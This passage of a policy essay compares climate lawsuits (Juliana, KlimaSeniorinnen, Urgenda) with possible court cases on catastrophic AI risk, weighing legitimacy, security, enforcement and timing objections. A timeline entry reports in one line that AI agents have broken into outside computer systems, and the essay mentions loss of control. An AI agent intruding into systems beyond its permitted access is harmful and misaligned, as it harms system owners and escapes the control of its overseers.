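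Judge Josephine Staton, who dissented in *Juliana*, compared the government to one that shuts down the country's only defences while an asteroid approaches. She argued that a court order could be worthwhile without solving climate change, because slowing the harm would help the plaintiffs. She pointed to the courts' long struggle to desegregate American schools. Her asteroid comparison fits a sudden AI catastrophe better than slow warming. But the plaintiffs accused the government of actively contributing to the danger, and a government that merely leaves AI companies alone has not shut down any defences. A government that repealed its own safety rules would be closer to her example.

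After the 2020 ruling the plaintiffs narrowed their demands, mainly to a declaration that the government was acting unlawfully. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered the dismissal of that version too, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which had lasted nearly ten years without a trial. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an American federal court would at least declare a failure to regulate AI unlawful.

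### National security and rival states

In *Rehman* (2001), a deportation case, the British judge Lord Hoffmann explained that courts defer to ministers on security because ministers have special information and because such decisions need a legitimacy that only people answerable to voters can give them. In a postscript written after the attacks of 11 September, he added that "in matters of national security, the cost of failure can be high". In the United States, Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1948 that foreign policy decisions involve "large elements of prophecy" and that judges lack the aptitude and facilities to make them. A government could make the same argument about AI, because a rule that slows its own companies might help a rival state, and a court would have little idea how far the rival had progressed.

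Courts can review government decisions about security. In 2004 Hoffmann himself voted against the British government in the *Belmarsh* case, which concerned the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The European Court examined the conduct of Russia's security forces at Beslan in detail. But in both cases the judges were assessing how a state had treated or protected particular people. Predicting whether a safety rule would make a country lose its lead in AI is much closer to what Jackson called prophecy.

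Eicke also thought the European Court should act with "extreme caution" because the climate treaties depend on trust among nearly 200 states, including large emitters that the Court cannot bind. He quoted the German Constitutional Court's *Neubauer* decision on the importance of trust, but the German judges had used the same idea to conclude that Germany must do its part, because other states will act only if they trust it to. Eicke's argument is in one way weaker for AI, because no treaty limits frontier AI and so a judgment could not upset one. It is also stronger in another way, because a state that obeyed the judgment would have no promise from its rivals to do the same.

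### Where AI is harder and where it is easier

The majority in *KlimaSeniorinnen* could answer many of these objections because governments had already settled the main facts. Before applying the law, the Court listed the facts it would take as established. A court hearing a case about AI could take much less as established.

| What the Court took as fact | Equivalent for catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|
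| Human activity is changing the climate | Companies are building more capable systems, but no catastrophe has begun |
| This seriously threatens human rights, now and in future | Experts disagree about the future threat |
| States know about it and can take effective measures | States know of the warnings; they have useful measures against misuse, but perhaps not against loss of control |
| The risks are lower if warming stays within 1.5 degrees | No agreed limit |
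| The world's current efforts are insufficient | Cannot be judged in the same way without an agreed limit |

The objections about legitimacy and competence therefore weigh more for AI. Judges who enforce a goal parliament has adopted can say they are holding politicians to their word, but if they choose the goal themselves, they are making policy. Security concerns also weigh more, because armed forces want the most capable models and governments see these models as a source of national power.

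The objections about competing interests and enforcement are weaker for AI than for climate change, at least for rules on developing the most capable models. Halting climate change requires changes throughout the economy, whereas a duty to test frontier models before release would fall directly on a handful of companies. Inspecting those companies for compliance would be a much smaller task than supervising US energy policy for decades. This advantage shrinks if a court order concerns how people use AI, since that affects hospitals, schools and most other employers. It also exists only in countries that have developers to inspect.

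### Seven years for one judgment

Eicke wrote that a law has often changed by the time the Court reviews it, and that litigation may slow governments down when they need to hurry. The Swiss case suggests how serious these problems would be for AI.

| Date | The Swiss case | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | The women write to the government | A program had beaten a leading Go player that March |
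| November 2018 | The first Swiss court dismisses their case | OpenAI had released its first GPT language model that June |
| May 2020 | The Federal Supreme Court dismisses their appeal | OpenAI describes GPT-3, which can write passable essays |
| November 2020 | They apply to Strasbourg | DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately |
| April 2024 | They win | ChatGPT is 16 months old |
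| December 2026 | Supervision of the judgment continues | AI agents have broken into outside computer systems |

The judgment came seven years and five months after the first letter. A ruling about AI on the same timetable would have relied on evidence about systems that played board games. The Swiss parliament also revised its CO₂ Act on 15 March 2024, after the judges had finished deliberating and about three weeks before they announced their decision. They therefore ruled partly on a gap in the law that parliament had just voted to close.

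National courts can be quicker. Urgenda sued the Dutch state in November 2013 and won in June 2015, and the order applied while the state appealed. The European Court can also act within days by asking a state to take interim measures, but only against an imminent risk of irreparable harm, and it refused a request for such measures over the collider at CERN. Parliaments are slow too, as with the EU's AI Act.

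Some orders would also go out of date sooner than others. A limit on training computation might be useless by the time the appeals ended, but an order to assess the risk every six months, publish the results and explain any decision not to act on them would still make sense. The pace of AI development is therefore a stronger reason for judges to prefer procedural orders than to stay out altogether.

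### Did the climate judgments change policy?

The Dutch court order changed government policy. The government closed the Hemweg coal power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, five years early, to help meet the court's target. In April 2020 it announced further measures, including limits on the remaining coal plants. Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25 percent below 1990 levels, so the state narrowly complied, partly by luck, since the pandemic reduced traffic and cheap gas displaced coal. Provisional figures for 2021 put emissions back above the level the court had set for 2020. A cap on coal power took effect in January 2022, but the government lifted it that June, when Russia was cutting gas supplies.

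The evidence from Switzerland is weaker. Wewerinke-Singh writes that parliament revised the CO₂ Act immediately after the judgment, but parliament voted before it. International IDEA also notes that the main laws Switzerland relied on predated the ruling. In January 2025 Switzerland promised to cut emissions by at least 65 percent by 2035, but the Paris Agreement required a new target from every party at about that time. The clearest effect was that Switzerland had to explain itself in several reports. In March 2025 the Committee of Ministers noted an initial carbon budget "with interest", as Swissinfo reported. By that September the Committee was no longer insisting on a budget for staying within 1.5 degrees, according to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2025), the association that had won the case.

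The Grantham Research Institute's *Submission to the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe* (2026) advised that independent climate advisory bodies, like the one Switzerland has refused to create, work better when the law obliges governments to consider their advice and give reasons for rejecting it. The same arrangement would be sensible for AI, because it leaves the decision with elected politicians.

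Part of the difference is that the Dutch court set a figure and a deadline, whereas the Strasbourg judges left both to Switzerland. That restraint helps to answer Eicke's objection, but it also made the judgment easier to resist. A Dutch government is also more likely to obey its own supreme court than a Swiss government is to accept every suggestion from a committee of foreign ministers' representatives. A court that ruled on AI today would have no agreed figure to impose, so its order would probably resemble the one against Switzerland, even if it were a national court.
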